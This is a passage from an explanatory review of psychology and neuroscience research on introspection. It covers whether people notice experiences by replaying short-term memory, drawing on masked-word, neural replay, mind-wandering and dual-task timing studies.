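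The results also count against a subtler possibility, that people glimpsed a few letters, such as "edg," and used "porcupine" to work out the rest. If they had, they should have known the case of these words about as well as the case of other words they named correctly. In the first experiment, people who had named the word correctly got its case right 93% of the time after an unrelated spoken word, but only 86% after a related one. In the second experiment, accuracy for position fell from 98.5% to 86%. In the third, accuracy for case fell by 6 percentage points.

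Rimsky Robert and colleagues describe people as "almost clueless" about the visual details of the words they recognised this way. An accuracy of 86% is far better than chance, so this can be true of only a minority of the words. If the related spoken word enabled people to name some extra words, and they had to guess the case or position of each one, the extra words would make up about 15% of the correct answers after a related word in the first experiment and about a quarter in the second.

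In four further experiments, with 72 people in total, the spoken word was now the same as the written one, and the researchers played it either before or after the masks. They compared it with a meaningless sound. If people were only combining the spoken word with letters they had glimpsed, the order should not have mattered.

| Spoken word | Detecting the written word | Naming it | Reporting its case or position |
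|---|---|---|---|
| Related, afterwards (51 people) | Better | Better | No better |
| Identical, afterwards (36 people) | Slightly better | Not tested | No better |
| Identical, beforehand (36 people) | Better at 36 and 48 milliseconds | Not tested | Better |

The order did matter, which counts against the idea that people were only combining clues. Another explanation is harder to rule out. If the brain has just processed "hedgehog" unconsciously, "hedgehog" or "porcupine" may be easier to take in over the headphones. Participants might have sensed this ease and taken it as a sign that a word had been on the screen. Their judgments would then have improved even if they had never become conscious of the written word. The researchers concede that people sometimes glimpsed letters in every condition, and that the visibility scales in the second experiment were too coarse to distinguish experiencing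 a word's meaning from experiencing its form.

### Which comes first, the experience or the look back?

The replay view assumes that people have an experience and then look back at it. If Sergent and her co-authors are right, attention can instead produce the experience. The patch leaves an unconscious trace, and the person experiences the patch only when attention reaches that trace, up to 400 milliseconds later. The same could be true of Exner's clock strokes.

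In that case, people can't safely assume that they had already experienced whatever they find in memory. Someone who looks back could be noticing an earlier experience or having it for the first time, and might not be able to tell which.

The philosopher Ned Block's work suggests the opposite interpretation. He thinks that at any moment people experience more than they can report or reason about. On this view, participants experienced the faint patch all along, and the cue only gave them access to it. The late-cue experiments would then be a laboratory version of replay. Rodríguez-San Esteban and colleagues discuss both interpretations and say they can't tell from their results which is right.

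Sperling's experiment is now central to the case for Block's view, because participants seem to have seen all the letters but could report only a few. Thibault and colleagues reply that this argument assumes a late cue can't make people conscious of something for the first time. Sperling's participants may have become conscious of the exact letters in a row only when the tone sounded. But the letters were easy to see, and an effect found with a barely visible patch may not carry over to them.

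Late experience doesn't count against replay in particular, and it doesn't support a separate layer either. A higher-order theorist can say that the trace stays unconscious until there is a thought about it, and a global workspace theorist can say that it does so until it is broadcast. The results are harder to reconcile with the local recurrency hypothesis, which identifies experience with sensory loops that masks are supposed to disrupt. But Rimsky Robert and colleagues call the masked-word results a challenge to the hypothesis, not a disproof, since related loops might exist at the level of word meaning.

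### How fast can people go through what they remember?

In 1966 Saul Sternberg gave people between one and six digits to remember and then showed them a single digit. They had to indicate as quickly as possible whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people scan the whole list one digit at a time, at more than 25 digits a second, and don't stop when they find a match. But later psychologists showed that the same result could occur if people check all the digits at once and each check takes longer when there are more of them. In that case 38 milliseconds would not be the time taken to check one digit.

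People can also stop something in working memory from fading by briefly turning their attention to it, which is called attentional refreshing. In experiments by Evie Vergauwe and colleagues, each extra item that people had to remember delayed another task by roughly 40 milliseconds, perhaps because they were refreshing the items. Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky assumed about 80 milliseconds per item in their computer model. At these speeds, someone could refresh four items in about 160 to 320 milliseconds.

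This makes the speed claim plausible. A look back that took a third of a second would be over before the end of most musical phrases, and the listener might well think they had noticed their enjoyment as it happened. But Sternberg's participants knew in advance what they would have to search for. Someone who notices an experience without a prompt first has to turn away from whatever they were attending to, then classify what they find as an experience. These estimates don't include the time for either step.

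### Replay in the human brain

Neuroscientists first found neural replay in rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fire in a certain order as a rat explores, and later fire in that order again while it sleeps. In *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans*, Schreiner and Staudigl (2020) distinguish this replay of a sequence from the recurrence of a single pattern of activity. Many human studies that use the word "replay" are about single patterns.

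In *Theta-Coupled Periodic Replay in Working Memory*, Fuentemilla, Penny and colleagues (2010) studied eight people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants looked at an indoor or outdoor scene for three seconds and kept it in mind for five more. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings which type of scene someone was looking at, then ran it on the five-second delay. The patterns it had learned for indoor and outdoor scenes recurred throughout the delay, and did so more often when people had to remember how the objects in the scene were arranged than when remembering any one object was enough.

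The recurrences tended to fall at a particular point in the brain's theta rhythm, here six cycles a second. People whose recurrences were more closely tied to the rhythm remembered the arrangements better, while the number of recurrences made no detectable difference. But with only eight participants, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the link with memory needs a larger study. The program also detected only the type of scene, not a replay of someone's experience of it.

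Jafarpour, Penny and colleagues (2017), in *Working Memory Replay Prioritizes Weakly Attended Events*, tested whether people replay a sequence in order while holding it in memory. They showed people a face, a banana and a chair in varying orders, followed by a five-second delay, and analysed MEG recordings from 14 participants. If people were rehearsing the sequence, the brain activity patterns for the three items should have appeared one after another. One item's pattern usually dominated the delay, and in 41% of trials it persisted for more than 1.1 seconds. They found no sign that the items recurred in order, either forwards or backwards.

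The dominant item was usually the one that had evoked the weakest early response in the visual parts of the brain, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people had given it the least attention. People remembered its details better if its pattern had persisted for a long time. If the brain does favour neglected items, this might help people notice experiences they had overlooked. But unlike a daydreaming reader, these participants knew that a test was coming and had good reason to work on whatever they had learned least well.

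*Fast-backward replay of sequentially memorized items in humans* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2018) provides the best human evidence for fast, ordered replay within short-term memory. The researchers recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 19 people who were remembering the tilts of two coloured bars and the order in which the bars had been cued. During the five-second delay, discs in the colours of the bars flickered at random on the screen, and the researchers worked out how the brain typically responded to a flicker in each colour.

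The response to the second bar's colour came about 170 milliseconds before the response to the first bar's, and the pattern repeated roughly every 390 milliseconds. The brain therefore seemed to run through the two items backwards within 200 to 400 milliseconds. The reversed order was clearer in people who remembered the second bar much better than the first. It also appeared when the researchers added 11 more participants.

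All of these timings start from a flicker on the screen. The researchers mention that the more recent item may be in a more excitable state, so a flicker in its colour sets off a response sooner. If so, the experiment shows how ready each memory was to respond, not that the brain was replaying the memories unprompted. They also found only a weaker trend when people had to remember three items.

### What the detection methods can miss

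*Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* (Kern, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) raised doubts about temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM), a popular way of finding replay. TDLM tests whether the pattern of brain activity for one item tends to follow the pattern for another after a fixed delay. The researchers taught people sequences of images, recorded their brain activity with MEG during eight minutes of rest, and found no replay when they applied TDLM.

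The researchers tested whether the method could have detected replay by inserting artificial replay into recordings from before people had seen the images. The method detected it only at about 80 sequences a minute, or about 130 with a stricter statistical threshold. The researchers consider such rates biologically implausible. In simulations that used entirely artificial brain activity, roughly ten sequences a minute had been enough, because the artificial data had clearer patterns and lacked the brain's own rhythms.

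These figures do not apply directly to the three working-memory studies, because none of them used TDLM. All three also recorded people who were deliberately keeping something in mind, when patterns might recur much more often than at rest. So the simulation is no reason to dismiss the recurring scenes found in 2010 or the backward order found in 2018, but it does suggest caution about the 2017 study's failure to find an order. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that their method may not have been sensitive enough, and nobody has inserted artificial sequences into their recordings to check.

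Kern and colleagues also found that replay scores differed between people even when there was no replay, and that these differences were large enough to hide a link between replay and memory that the researchers had built into the data. They estimated that detecting such a link with their method would take more than 160 participants. The exact number may not apply to other methods, but it suggests that correlations from eight participants, or comparisons between two groups of nine, may be unreliable.

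### Replay without noticing

Even the clearest of these findings would cover only the first three steps of the replay account. The researchers could tell that the brain was representing an indoor scene, a face or the colour of a bar. They did not ask whether participants were aware of having seen these things, and the task did not require participants to think about that. A recurring pattern for a banana may mean only that the person is thinking about a banana again, just as replaying an experience of red produces the experience of red again.

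A more direct test would compare moments when people spontaneously notice an experience with similar moments when they don't. If the replay view is right and people look back through neural replay, patterns of brain activity from the preceding second or two should recur just before people notice the experience, and less often when they don't notice it.

Neural replay also seems to occur without any noticing. Schreiner and Staudigl describe an experiment in which people learned word pairs and then slept. When the researchers played some of the words during non-REM sleep, patterns of brain activity from the earlier recall returned. People sometimes dream in non-REM sleep, so the participants may have been experiencing something, but they were probably not reflecting on it.

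People may not need continuous replay to keep something available. Jafarpour and colleagues mention the possibility that the brain holds some items in an "activity-silent" state, perhaps through temporary changes in the connections between neurons, and revives them when a person attends to them. People could then still look back at an experience, but there might be no replay to detect until they did.

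Many participants in the 2026 study told the researchers that parts of the image sequence had flashed before their eyes while they were resting. They evidently noticed these experiences, but the analysis of their brain activity found no replay. Kern and colleagues treat the reports as anecdotal and note that the evidence for a link between neural replay and what people say they experience is mixed.

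## What happens when people notice that their mind has wandered?

In the late-cue experiments, a dimmed ring or a spoken word turned people's attention back to what they had just been shown. A reader whose mind has wandered usually gets no such cue. Psychologists measure mind-wandering during reading in two ways. Readers press a key whenever they catch themselves thinking about something else. At unpredictable moments, they also answer a thought probe, a question on the computer about whether their mind was wandering just before it appeared.

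Seli, Ralph and colleagues (2017), in *Intentionality and meta-awareness of mind wandering*, explain why researchers need both measures. If people always knew when their minds were wandering, they would press the key and return to the text, and the probes would rarely catch them wandering. So when probes do catch people, some of their wandering has presumably gone unnoticed.

Schooler, Reichle and Halpern (2004), in *Zoning out while reading*, ran one version of the experiment with the key alone and another with both the key and probes. Dean, in *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?*, reports that readers caught themselves zoning out about 5.4 times in 45 minutes, and that the probes found them zoning out about 13% of the time. They often said they had been unaware of zoning out, particularly when a probe had caught them. They were thinking about the text in less than 3% of cases, and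 more often about school (27%), fantasies (19%) or themselves (11%). In 18% of cases they said they had been thinking about nothing.

Key presses may undercount how often readers notice that their mind has wandered. The American Scholar's *When the Mind Wanders, the Eyes Stay the Course* describes a 2010 study in which four students read all of *Sense and Sensibility*, which took about 15 hours. They said they were zoning out at 9% of the probes, not far below the earlier figure, but caught themselves only about 22 times each, or roughly 1.5 times an hour, compared with 7 times an hour in the 2004 study. They may have noticed less often, or they may have grown tired of pressing the key.

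People can also know that their mind is wandering and let it continue. Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues therefore began asking people whether they had been aware of it. They called wandering with awareness "tuning out" and wandering without it "zoning out." Being aware of wandering is different from intending it, since a person can start a daydream on purpose and then stop being aware of it, or drift into one by accident and notice it while it continues. Smallwood's participants responded faster in a simple task when they had been zoning out than when they had been tuning out. Seli and two co-authors found no such difference between accidental and deliberate wandering, although Seli and colleagues call that null result weak evidence.

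### Alcohol and craving

Sayette, Reichle and Schooler (2009), in *Lost in the Sauce*, tested whether alcohol affects how people notice their mind wandering. They recruited 54 male social drinkers and gave half vodka with cranberry juice, which brought their blood alcohol to an average of 0.067%. The others drank flat tonic water and juice from a glass smeared with vodka, and all of them later reported having drunk vodka. The men then had half an hour to read the opening chapters of *War and Peace*. Each probe came two to four minutes after the last probe or key press.

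Sayette, Schooler and Reichle (2010), in *Out for a Smoke*, gave the same reading task to 44 people who smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day and had not smoked for at least six hours. Some of them then smoked a cigarette before reading. In both studies, the researchers left out a few people who had understood almost nothing of the text.

| | Placebo | Alcohol | Had just smoked | Craving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
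| Probes that caught people wandering | 12% | 25% | 5.6% | 19.9% |
| Times people caught themselves | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| Average reading time | 24 min | 22 min | 27 min | 26 min |
| Estimated minutes of wandering per self-catch | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

When probed, drinkers were mind-wandering about twice as often as the placebo group, yet they caught themselves no more often. Sayette and colleagues calculated that if the drinkers had been as good at noticing as the placebo group, they would have caught themselves about 3.09 times (1.48 × 2.09). The corresponding figure for the craving smokers was 4.19. Both groups caught themselves significantly less often than these figures.

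This calculation assumes that twice as much wandering gives people twice as many episodes to catch. But noticing usually ends an episode, so people who are slow to notice will have longer episodes, not necessarily more of them. The last row of the table avoids this assumption by estimating how much time people spent wandering per catch. That estimate still suggests that noticing became less than half as frequent.

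It also means that alcohol could increase wandering partly by slowing down noticing. Suppose people start to wander at a rate *a* for each minute they spend reading attentively. Once they are wandering, they notice at a rate *n* and receive probes at a rate *q*, and either brings them back to the text. Over a long session:

share of time spent wandering = *a* / (*a* + *n* + *q*)

The placebo group's results correspond to rates of about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.28 a minute, which means they spent 12% of their time wandering. If alcohol had only reduced *n* to 0.22, the drinkers would have spent about 18% of their time wandering. The actual figure was 25%, so alcohol probably also made people start wandering more often. The same calculation for craving gives about 10%, but the actual figure was 20%. These estimates are rough because the typical participant had only one or two episodes of each kind.

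Sayette and colleagues conclude that the processes that cause a thought are distinct from those that let people notice it. This is consistent with both the replay view and the separate-layer view, since neither implies that people notice a daydream by the same process that started it. The drinkers might also have noticed their minds wandering but been less inclined to press the key.

### What makes people notice?

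Like Minsky, Schooler thinks that failure can trigger reflection. He suggested in 2002 that an unconscious system constantly checks whether people are failing at their goals or having thoughts they don't want. When it detects a serious failure, or when people have a strong emotion, they turn their attention to what they are experiencing.

A system like this could be a separate mechanism without being a separate layer of awareness. If a reader notices a daydream because the page has stopped making sense, the brain only needs to detect the problem with comprehension, without representing the daydream. Some triggers are external. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* gives the example of a researcher who is thinking about career goals at a red light and realises it only when another driver honks.

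A system that detects unwanted thoughts is closer to a separate layer of awareness, because it has to respond to the thoughts themselves. But it might respond only to their topic. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit could have a detector for anything to do with cigarettes, which might respond the same way to a thought about smoking as to a packet on the table.

Failing to understand a text doesn't reliably make people notice that their mind has wandered. Sayette and colleagues cite studies in which people had understood less of the text when a probe caught them wandering than when they caught themselves. This may be because unnoticed episodes last longer, but it also shows that people can miss much of a text before they notice. A student interviewed in *Mind wandering in reading* knew something was wrong but still didn't keep her mind on the text, and said she had read the same sentence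 almost five times without really knowing what she was reading.

In *The myth of cognitive agency*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) argues that people whose minds are wandering have temporarily lost the ability to stop their own train of thought, because they have forgotten that they can. They have to become aware of the wandering before they can end it deliberately. If he is right, they can't simply decide to notice that their minds have wandered.

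Metzinger also says that people typically don't experience the moment when they drift off. He compares it to the attentional blink, a brief lapse in which people miss something shown shortly after an item they were looking for. A reader who replayed the last few seconds would therefore find a daydream already in progress and have to work out when it began, perhaps from the last sentence they remember.

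### Working memory and meditation

The alcohol and craving results fit the replay view's prediction that people notice mind-wandering less when their short-term memory is full or impaired. Earlier research found that alcohol reduces working-memory capacity, and Sayette and colleagues suggest that craving takes up working memory that people would otherwise use to notice they are distracted.

But alcohol and craving have many other effects, and LeDoux's version of the separate-layer view makes the same prediction. Sayette and colleagues think reduced capacity explains only part of what alcohol did. They cite a 2007 study by Michael Kane and colleagues, which found that people with low working-memory capacity were more likely to be mind-wandering when probed during demanding activities. These people may be worse at noticing that their minds have wandered, or worse at keeping their minds on a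 task. A better test would compare how often people with high and low capacity catch themselves per minute of mind-wandering.

Studies of meditation also have trouble distinguishing whether people drift off less often or catch themselves sooner. In 2013 Michael Mrazek, Schooler and colleagues randomly assigned 48 students to a two-week course in either mindfulness or nutrition. Afterwards, the mindfulness group had fewer distracting thoughts during a reading test, and did better on that test and on a measure of working memory. This is good evidence that a short course can reduce wandering, at least for a while. It doesn't show that the students became better at noticing, because they may just have drifted off less often.

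Counting key presses alone would not show whether a meditation course improved noticing. The course might improve noticing and still reduce the number of self-catches, because a student who hardly ever drifted off would have little to catch. Meditators may also be more eager to report their lapses.

Different kinds of meditation may also train different abilities. In his reply to Gottschling, Schooler suggests that the practice of giving each experience a short label, such as "thinking" or "feeling," resembles explicit meta-awareness. He likens open monitoring, in which people follow their experience from moment to moment, to the continuous, unspoken kind. On the replay account, labelling would train people to classify what they find when they look back.

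### Noticed and unnoticed wandering in the brain

If noticing requires a separate mechanism, some part of the brain might be more active when people know that their mind is wandering than when they don't. Christoff, Gordon and colleagues (2009) made this comparison with 15 students in *Experience sampling during fMRI reveals default network and executive system contributions*. The students saw a digit every two seconds and had to respond to every digit except 3, a task dull enough to encourage mind-wandering. About once a minute, they answered a probe by rating on seven-point scales how focused they had been on the task and how aware they had been of where their attention was. Each student answered 96 probes.

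The students had been off task at 43% of the probes. They said they had been unaware of this in 45% of those cases and aware of it in 44%, and gave the middle rating in the rest. The researchers then analysed brain activity in the ten seconds before each probe.

When people's minds wandered, activity increased in the default network, which is often active when people have no task to do, and in executive regions, which people use for demanding tasks. Both increases were larger when people were unaware of the wandering. No region was significantly more active when they were aware of it.

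At first sight, this counts against a separate layer of awareness. Activity in the front of the prefrontal cortex is especially hard to reconcile with such a layer, because earlier studies had linked this region to awareness of one's own thoughts, yet it was more active when people were unaware that their mind was wandering. Christoff and colleagues suggest that people may have been aware of what they were thinking but not that their mind was wandering, and that the same regions may produce both kinds of awareness.

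The evidence is weak, however. Each student contributed only about 18 stretches of aware wandering and 18 of unaware wandering, so the study could easily have missed a small difference. Greater activity in a network during deep absorption could also hide extra activity due to awareness. Christoff and colleagues warn against inferring people's mental activity from which regions were active, since a region such as the front of the prefrontal cortex has many functions.

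The comparison also leaves out the moment of noticing. In unaware episodes, people noticed only when the probe arrived, after the ten seconds had ended, while in aware episodes they might have noticed at any point, perhaps before the ten seconds began. *Real-time fMRI-triggered experience sampling* notes that probes at random times capture only a small fraction of people's spontaneous experiences, and tests using brain activity to time the probes. To study noticing, researchers could also examine the seconds before people press a key to report that they have caught their mind wandering.

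The study found that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers think detects conflicts, was more active during unaware wandering. This complicates explanations of what triggers noticing, because people should have been more likely to notice if the region had been detecting the conflict between daydreaming and the task. Christoff and colleagues suggest that it was responding to conflicts within the daydream, such as an unresolved personal problem. Sayette and colleagues similarly suggest that in smokers it may be responding to the conflicts involved in craving. Either way, detecting a conflict is not enough to make someone notice that their mind has wandered.

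### What was missing before the probe?

On the separate-layer view, a reader who is daydreaming about a beach experiences the beach but has no further mental state that represents the experience as a daydream. The probe makes them form one. Because people can usually answer the probe immediately, the mechanism that produces this further state must have been intact but idle.

On the replay view, the last few seconds of the daydream were already in short-term memory, but the reader didn't attend to them until the probe. This would explain why people can answer the probe, but not why they hadn't attended to those memories sooner. A continuing daydream keeps leaving fresh traces, so fading memory can't be why the placebo group spent about two minutes mind-wandering for each time they caught themselves. The delay must come from whatever turns attention to the traces, or from recognising them as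 a daydream.

A probe may help people notice that their mind has wandered, because it interrupts the daydream and mentions zoning out. People who catch themselves have to think to check without being prompted. The gap between probe-caught and self-caught mind wandering could therefore reflect how rarely people ask themselves whether their mind has wandered, whichever view is right about how they answer.

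A sceptic would question the answers themselves. Perhaps people don't remember what they were experiencing just before a probe and instead infer it. They might conclude that their mind had wandered because they can't recall the last sentence, or that they were unaware of the wandering because they hadn't pressed the key. The 2025 primer acknowledges that people can establish only in retrospect, "if at all," that they were zoning out.

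People's behaviour before a probe partly supports their answers. In *The effects of cannabis on mind-wandering*, people reported more wandering when their response times over the preceding trials had been more variable, and this held in all three sessions. The students in Christoff's study made more errors before probes at which they said they were off task. But people may sense when they are performing badly and use that as a clue that their mind has wandered.

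The content of the reports is harder to explain this way. Forgetting a sentence of Tolstoy gives readers no reason to say they were thinking about school. The simpler explanation is that they remember the topic, though they might invent a plausible one. The 18% of cases in which people said they had been thinking about nothing are less clear. Their minds may have been blank, they may have had experiences they could no longer recall, or they may have inferred that their minds had wandered because they remembered nothing of the text.

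The evidence also supports reports of being unaware less consistently than reports of being off task. Some studies have found more errors during unaware wandering, but the students in Christoff's study were equally fast and accurate whether or not they said they had been aware of their wandering.

According to the primer, 58 patients with schizophrenia in one study reported less mind wandering than healthy people, while patients in a smaller study reported more. The primer notes that people can report wandering accurately only if they are aware of their own mental states, which is often difficult for these patients. The 58 patients may have wandered less, or they may have failed to recognise wandering even when probed.

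### What does "taking stock" involve?

Gottschling objects that Schooler never says exactly what people do when they "take stock" of their experience. Calling a representation "explicit" could mean that it is itself conscious, or that it uses concepts or symbols. Some kinds of reflection can't be what he means. For example, she thinks people unconsciously categorize what they perceive and distinguish themselves from the world whenever they experience anything, so neither process can set meta-awareness apart from ordinary experience.

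She suggests that reflection comes in degrees. The brain may represent an experience at several levels, and other processes may have access to only some of them. A person could then be partly aware of a daydream, for instance by having access to its mood but not its topic.

She also doubts that mind wandering is a good example of someone failing to notice an experience. Schooler describes meta-awareness as re-representing the contents of experience, but a wandering mind goes through a series of thoughts, images and feelings. When the reader notices the wandering, it is unclear which of these they have re-represented, if any.

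Schooler's reply deals mainly with a different objection, that he can't distinguish experiences people can't access from unconscious processes. He answers that he never said people lack access to their daydreams. He argues that readers who are surprised to find their minds have wandered can typically report what they were thinking about, so they must have been experiencing it. This is reasonable for most daydreams, though it depends on the reports being memories and not reconstructions.

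He welcomes finer distinctions. He thinks continuous monitoring may range from dim to explicit, while the sudden realisation that one's mind has wandered may be a more discrete event. But he doesn't say what happens in that event, which was Gottschling's main question.

Noticing that your mind has wandered may involve more than noticing an experience. A reader could be aware of imagining a beach and still not realise that they were supposed to be reading. To think "my mind has wandered," they also have to remember what they meant to be doing and see that the beach has nothing to do with it. A reader who is drunk or has a craving might fail to notice because they have forgotten what they meant to be doing, even if they could still represent or replay the daydream.

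## How accurate are reports of an experience that has just passed?

Research on mind-wandering relies on people's reports of the moments before a probe, so it matters how often those reports are wrong. The errors are also evidence about how noticing works. The replay view predicts more errors as time passes or when something interferes with the memory trace. If noticing instead depends on a separate state that represents the experience, that state could misdescribe it immediately and in the same way each time.

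The contrast isn't perfectly sharp, because on the replay view people still have to classify the contents of short-term memory, and they can make mistakes even while the memory trace is fresh. So an error in an immediate report is evidence only against versions of the view in which a report simply copies the trace.

### What people can and cannot report

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that some verbal reports are much more trustworthy than others. They classified reports by when people give them and by how much people must first transform the information (Dehaene, 2011, *Introspection et métacognition*). Someone may voice what is in mind, recode it into another form, or answer a question that has little to do with the original experience. Ericsson and Simon concluded that reports can be very accurate when people directly voice what is in short-term memory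 at that moment.

Dehaene cites a 1972 experiment by Kroll and Kellicut as an example of accurate reporting. People tried to remember three letters while doing a distracting task, and also reported how many times they had silently repeated the letters. These counts predicted recall better than objective measures of rehearsal did. People may have remembered each repetition, or they may have inferred the number from how easily the letters came to mind.

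People can report some steps of a single sum but not others. In a written summary of the same lectures, Dehaene points out that someone who adds 23 and 18 can usually say which steps they took, but has no idea how they got from 2 + 1 to 3. On Ericsson and Simon's account, this is because the intermediate results pass through short-term memory, but the process that produces each one does not.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson were much more pessimistic in 1977. They concluded that people explain themselves with the same everyday theories that they apply to others. In one of their studies, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they didn't mention its position, and they denied that position had mattered when someone suggested it. In another study, people rated a job applicant's flexibility very differently if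 they had heard that the applicant spilled coffee during the interview, but they were unaware of this influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's explanations of their own behaviour closely matched what outside observers guessed.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people have access to the *causes* of their behaviour, and thought people could know their current sensations with "near certainty." The shoppers presumably never experienced the position of the stockings as a reason for choosing them. Their short-term memory therefore held no such reason, and their failure to report it is not evidence against the replay view.

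The shoppers gave an answer anyway, which is a problem for both views. When people don't remember the answer, they can invent one without realising that they are no longer remembering. They may also expect to have an answer. In experiments by Nichols (2011), people overestimated how much of their minds they could introspect, particularly for decisions, although they did not assume that they could introspect everything.

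### A delay that people do not notice

Response times are easier to check than reasons, because a computer can record them. Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (*Limits on introspection*, 2008) asked people after every trial to estimate how long they had taken to respond. When the only task was to compare two numbers, the estimates closely followed the real times. The researchers then gave people two tasks in quick succession, first judging a tone and then comparing numbers. People took much longer to respond to the number when it came soon after the tone, but their estimates of that response time didn't change.

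Psychologists usually explain the slowing by dividing each task into perception, a decision and a movement. People can perceive the number while they are still deciding about the tone, but they can make only one decision at a time, so the second decision has to wait.

Suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, a decision 300 and a movement 100, and the number appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person has perceived the number by 150 milliseconds, but the decision about the tone does not end until 400, so the decision about the number starts 250 milliseconds late. The second response comes at 800 milliseconds, 750 after the number appeared instead of the usual 500.

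Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, looked for the missing wait. They first trained people to estimate short intervals, by having them judge the lengths of tones and telling them the right answers. The trained estimates correlated at 0.90 with the real lengths. After each trial of the double task, people then answered four questions:

- How long did you take to respond to the sound?
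- How long did you take to respond to the visual target?
- How much time passed between the sound and the visual target?
- Did the visual target appear before or after you had decided about the sound, and by how much?

People judged their first response time well. But they overestimated the time between the two targets when it was short, by about 250 milliseconds when the targets appeared together. They were also largely unaware that their processing of the second target had been delayed. Marti and colleagues concluded that people become conscious of the second target only after they finish deciding about the first.

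If that is right, attention to the first task kept people from experiencing the second target during the wait, so short-term memory held no experience of it to replay. They were wrong about when the target appeared but may have been right about when they experienced it. Their estimates also fit a separate-layer explanation, in which people experienced the target on time but the state representing that experience formed late because the brain was busy.

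Marti and colleagues' explanation also predicts that responses to the number should seem faster when it comes soon after the tone than when it comes long after, but their data did not confirm this. Bryce and Bratzke (2014) worked out the prediction with simulations in *Introspective reports of reaction times in dual-tasks reflect experienced difficulty*, but the made-up durations above also show it. If people become conscious of the number only at 400 milliseconds and respond at 800, the response should seem to have taken 400. When the number comes long after the tone, they become conscious of it without delay, and the response should seem to take the full 500.

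| Time from tone to number | Real response time | Estimate if awareness of the number is delayed | Estimate if people go by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 750 ms | 400 ms | The same in both cases |
| 1,250 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms | The same in both cases |

So people should have thought they responded faster when the two tasks were close together. But in both studies, their estimates stayed flat. Bryce and Bratzke propose that people judge their speed by how difficult each task felt. Waiting for the first decision doesn't make the second one harder, so the estimate stays the same. They also point out that Corallo and colleagues found similar overestimates of short gaps when people did neither task and only judged the time between the targets. These overestimates may reflect the familiar tendency to guess towards the middle of a range.

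The method of asking also causes some of the inaccuracy. Bryce and Bratzke (2017), in *Are participants' reports of their own reaction times reliable?*, replayed one group's trials to 16 new people. They saw and heard the same targets and felt a vibration in the left or right hand whenever the original participant had pressed a key. The original participants had been 360 milliseconds slower on the second of their two tasks when the targets were close together. The new group did not report this delay on the usual scale, although they only had to keep track of time.

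Bryce and Bratzke then let people reconstruct each trial by placing four markers on a timeline, one for each target and one for each response. People who had only observed the trials now reproduced the delay, but those who had performed the tasks still did not. Short-term memory can evidently hold the order and spacing of four events, but doing two tasks at once prevents people from recording them properly or keeping them.

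In later timeline experiments, even people who performed both tasks could notice the delay. The sound came first in the original studies. When a visual symbol came first and the tone second, people reported that they had been slower on the second task, in three separate experiments with 16 people each. A general block on awareness should not depend on which sense comes first. One explanation is that the tone and the clicks of the two keys form a short rhythm, which people can hold in auditory memory. Different people did the two versions, so testing the same people on both would be more convincing.

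These experiments make the missing wait look more like a failure of memory than a gap in awareness, which fits the replay view's emphasis on memory. But fading doesn't seem to cause the failure. When the sound came first, people's reconstructions were more accurate if more time passed between the two middle events, even though the longer trial made the first events older. Apparently people need time to store what happened. The experiments also tested when people thought events had occurred, and someone can remember that a click followed a tone without thinking about their experience of either.

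People also seem to infer some of their answers from other things they know. Bratzke and Bryce (2022), in *Subjective estimates of total processing time in dual-tasking*, found that people could estimate the length of a whole trial quite accurately while missing the delay in the second response. People who estimated whole trials in the first half of the experiment later gave estimates of the separate responses that followed the same pattern as the totals, although the real response times did not. Pavailler, Gevers and Burle point out that estimated times can correlate with real ones even if people infer them from cues unrelated to time.

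### Naming a letter that was barely seen

The replay view less easily explains cases in which people remember something but say they hardly experienced it. Bowman, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment*, analysed experiments in which people watched a stream of digits containing a red letter and then a white one, with each item shown for 90 milliseconds. Afterwards, people rated how visible the white letter had been, from "not seen" to "maximal visibility," and then named both letters, guessing if necessary.

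Streams like this produce the attentional blink, so people often miss the second letter. But they named the white letter more often when it came immediately after the red one than when one to three digits came between the two. Yet they rated it least visible when it came immediately after the red one.

To measure how far the ratings tracked what people knew, Bowman and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the letter shown, *X*, and the letter named, *Y*:

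I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*, *Y*)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. There were 21 possible letters. If they were equally likely, the mutual information would be log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, for someone who always named the right letter, and zero for someone who guessed at random. The researchers calculated it separately for letters that people rated as more visible and less visible, and subtracted the second figure from the first. A large difference means people know more about the letters they say they saw well. The difference was strikingly small when the white letter came immediately after the red one.

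Bowman and colleagues suggest that people can store two letters at the same time but experience them only one after the other. The experience of the white letter can't start until the experience of the red one has ended, and by then little is left of the white letter's signal. On this interpretation the low ratings are accurate, and people can remember a letter they barely experienced, if they experienced it at all. The researchers say this needs more evidence.

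If they are right, people don't simply assume that they experienced whatever they find in memory. They must have some other information about how well they saw the letter. That information could come from a separate state that represents the experience. But a defender of replay can say that it comes from the memory trace itself, which may preserve the letter's identity and little of its appearance. People would then remember which letter it was but little of how it looked, and conclude that they hadn't seen it well.

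A third possibility is that people saw the letter clearly but forgot its appearance before they rated its visibility. Recordings of brain activity make this less likely. The P3, a brain wave that often follows a consciously detected stimulus, lasted longer when people rated the white letter as highly visible. The difference therefore began within about a second of the letter, probably before people gave their ratings. But it could reflect how well people stored the letter's appearance, in which case poor memory would still explain the low ratings.

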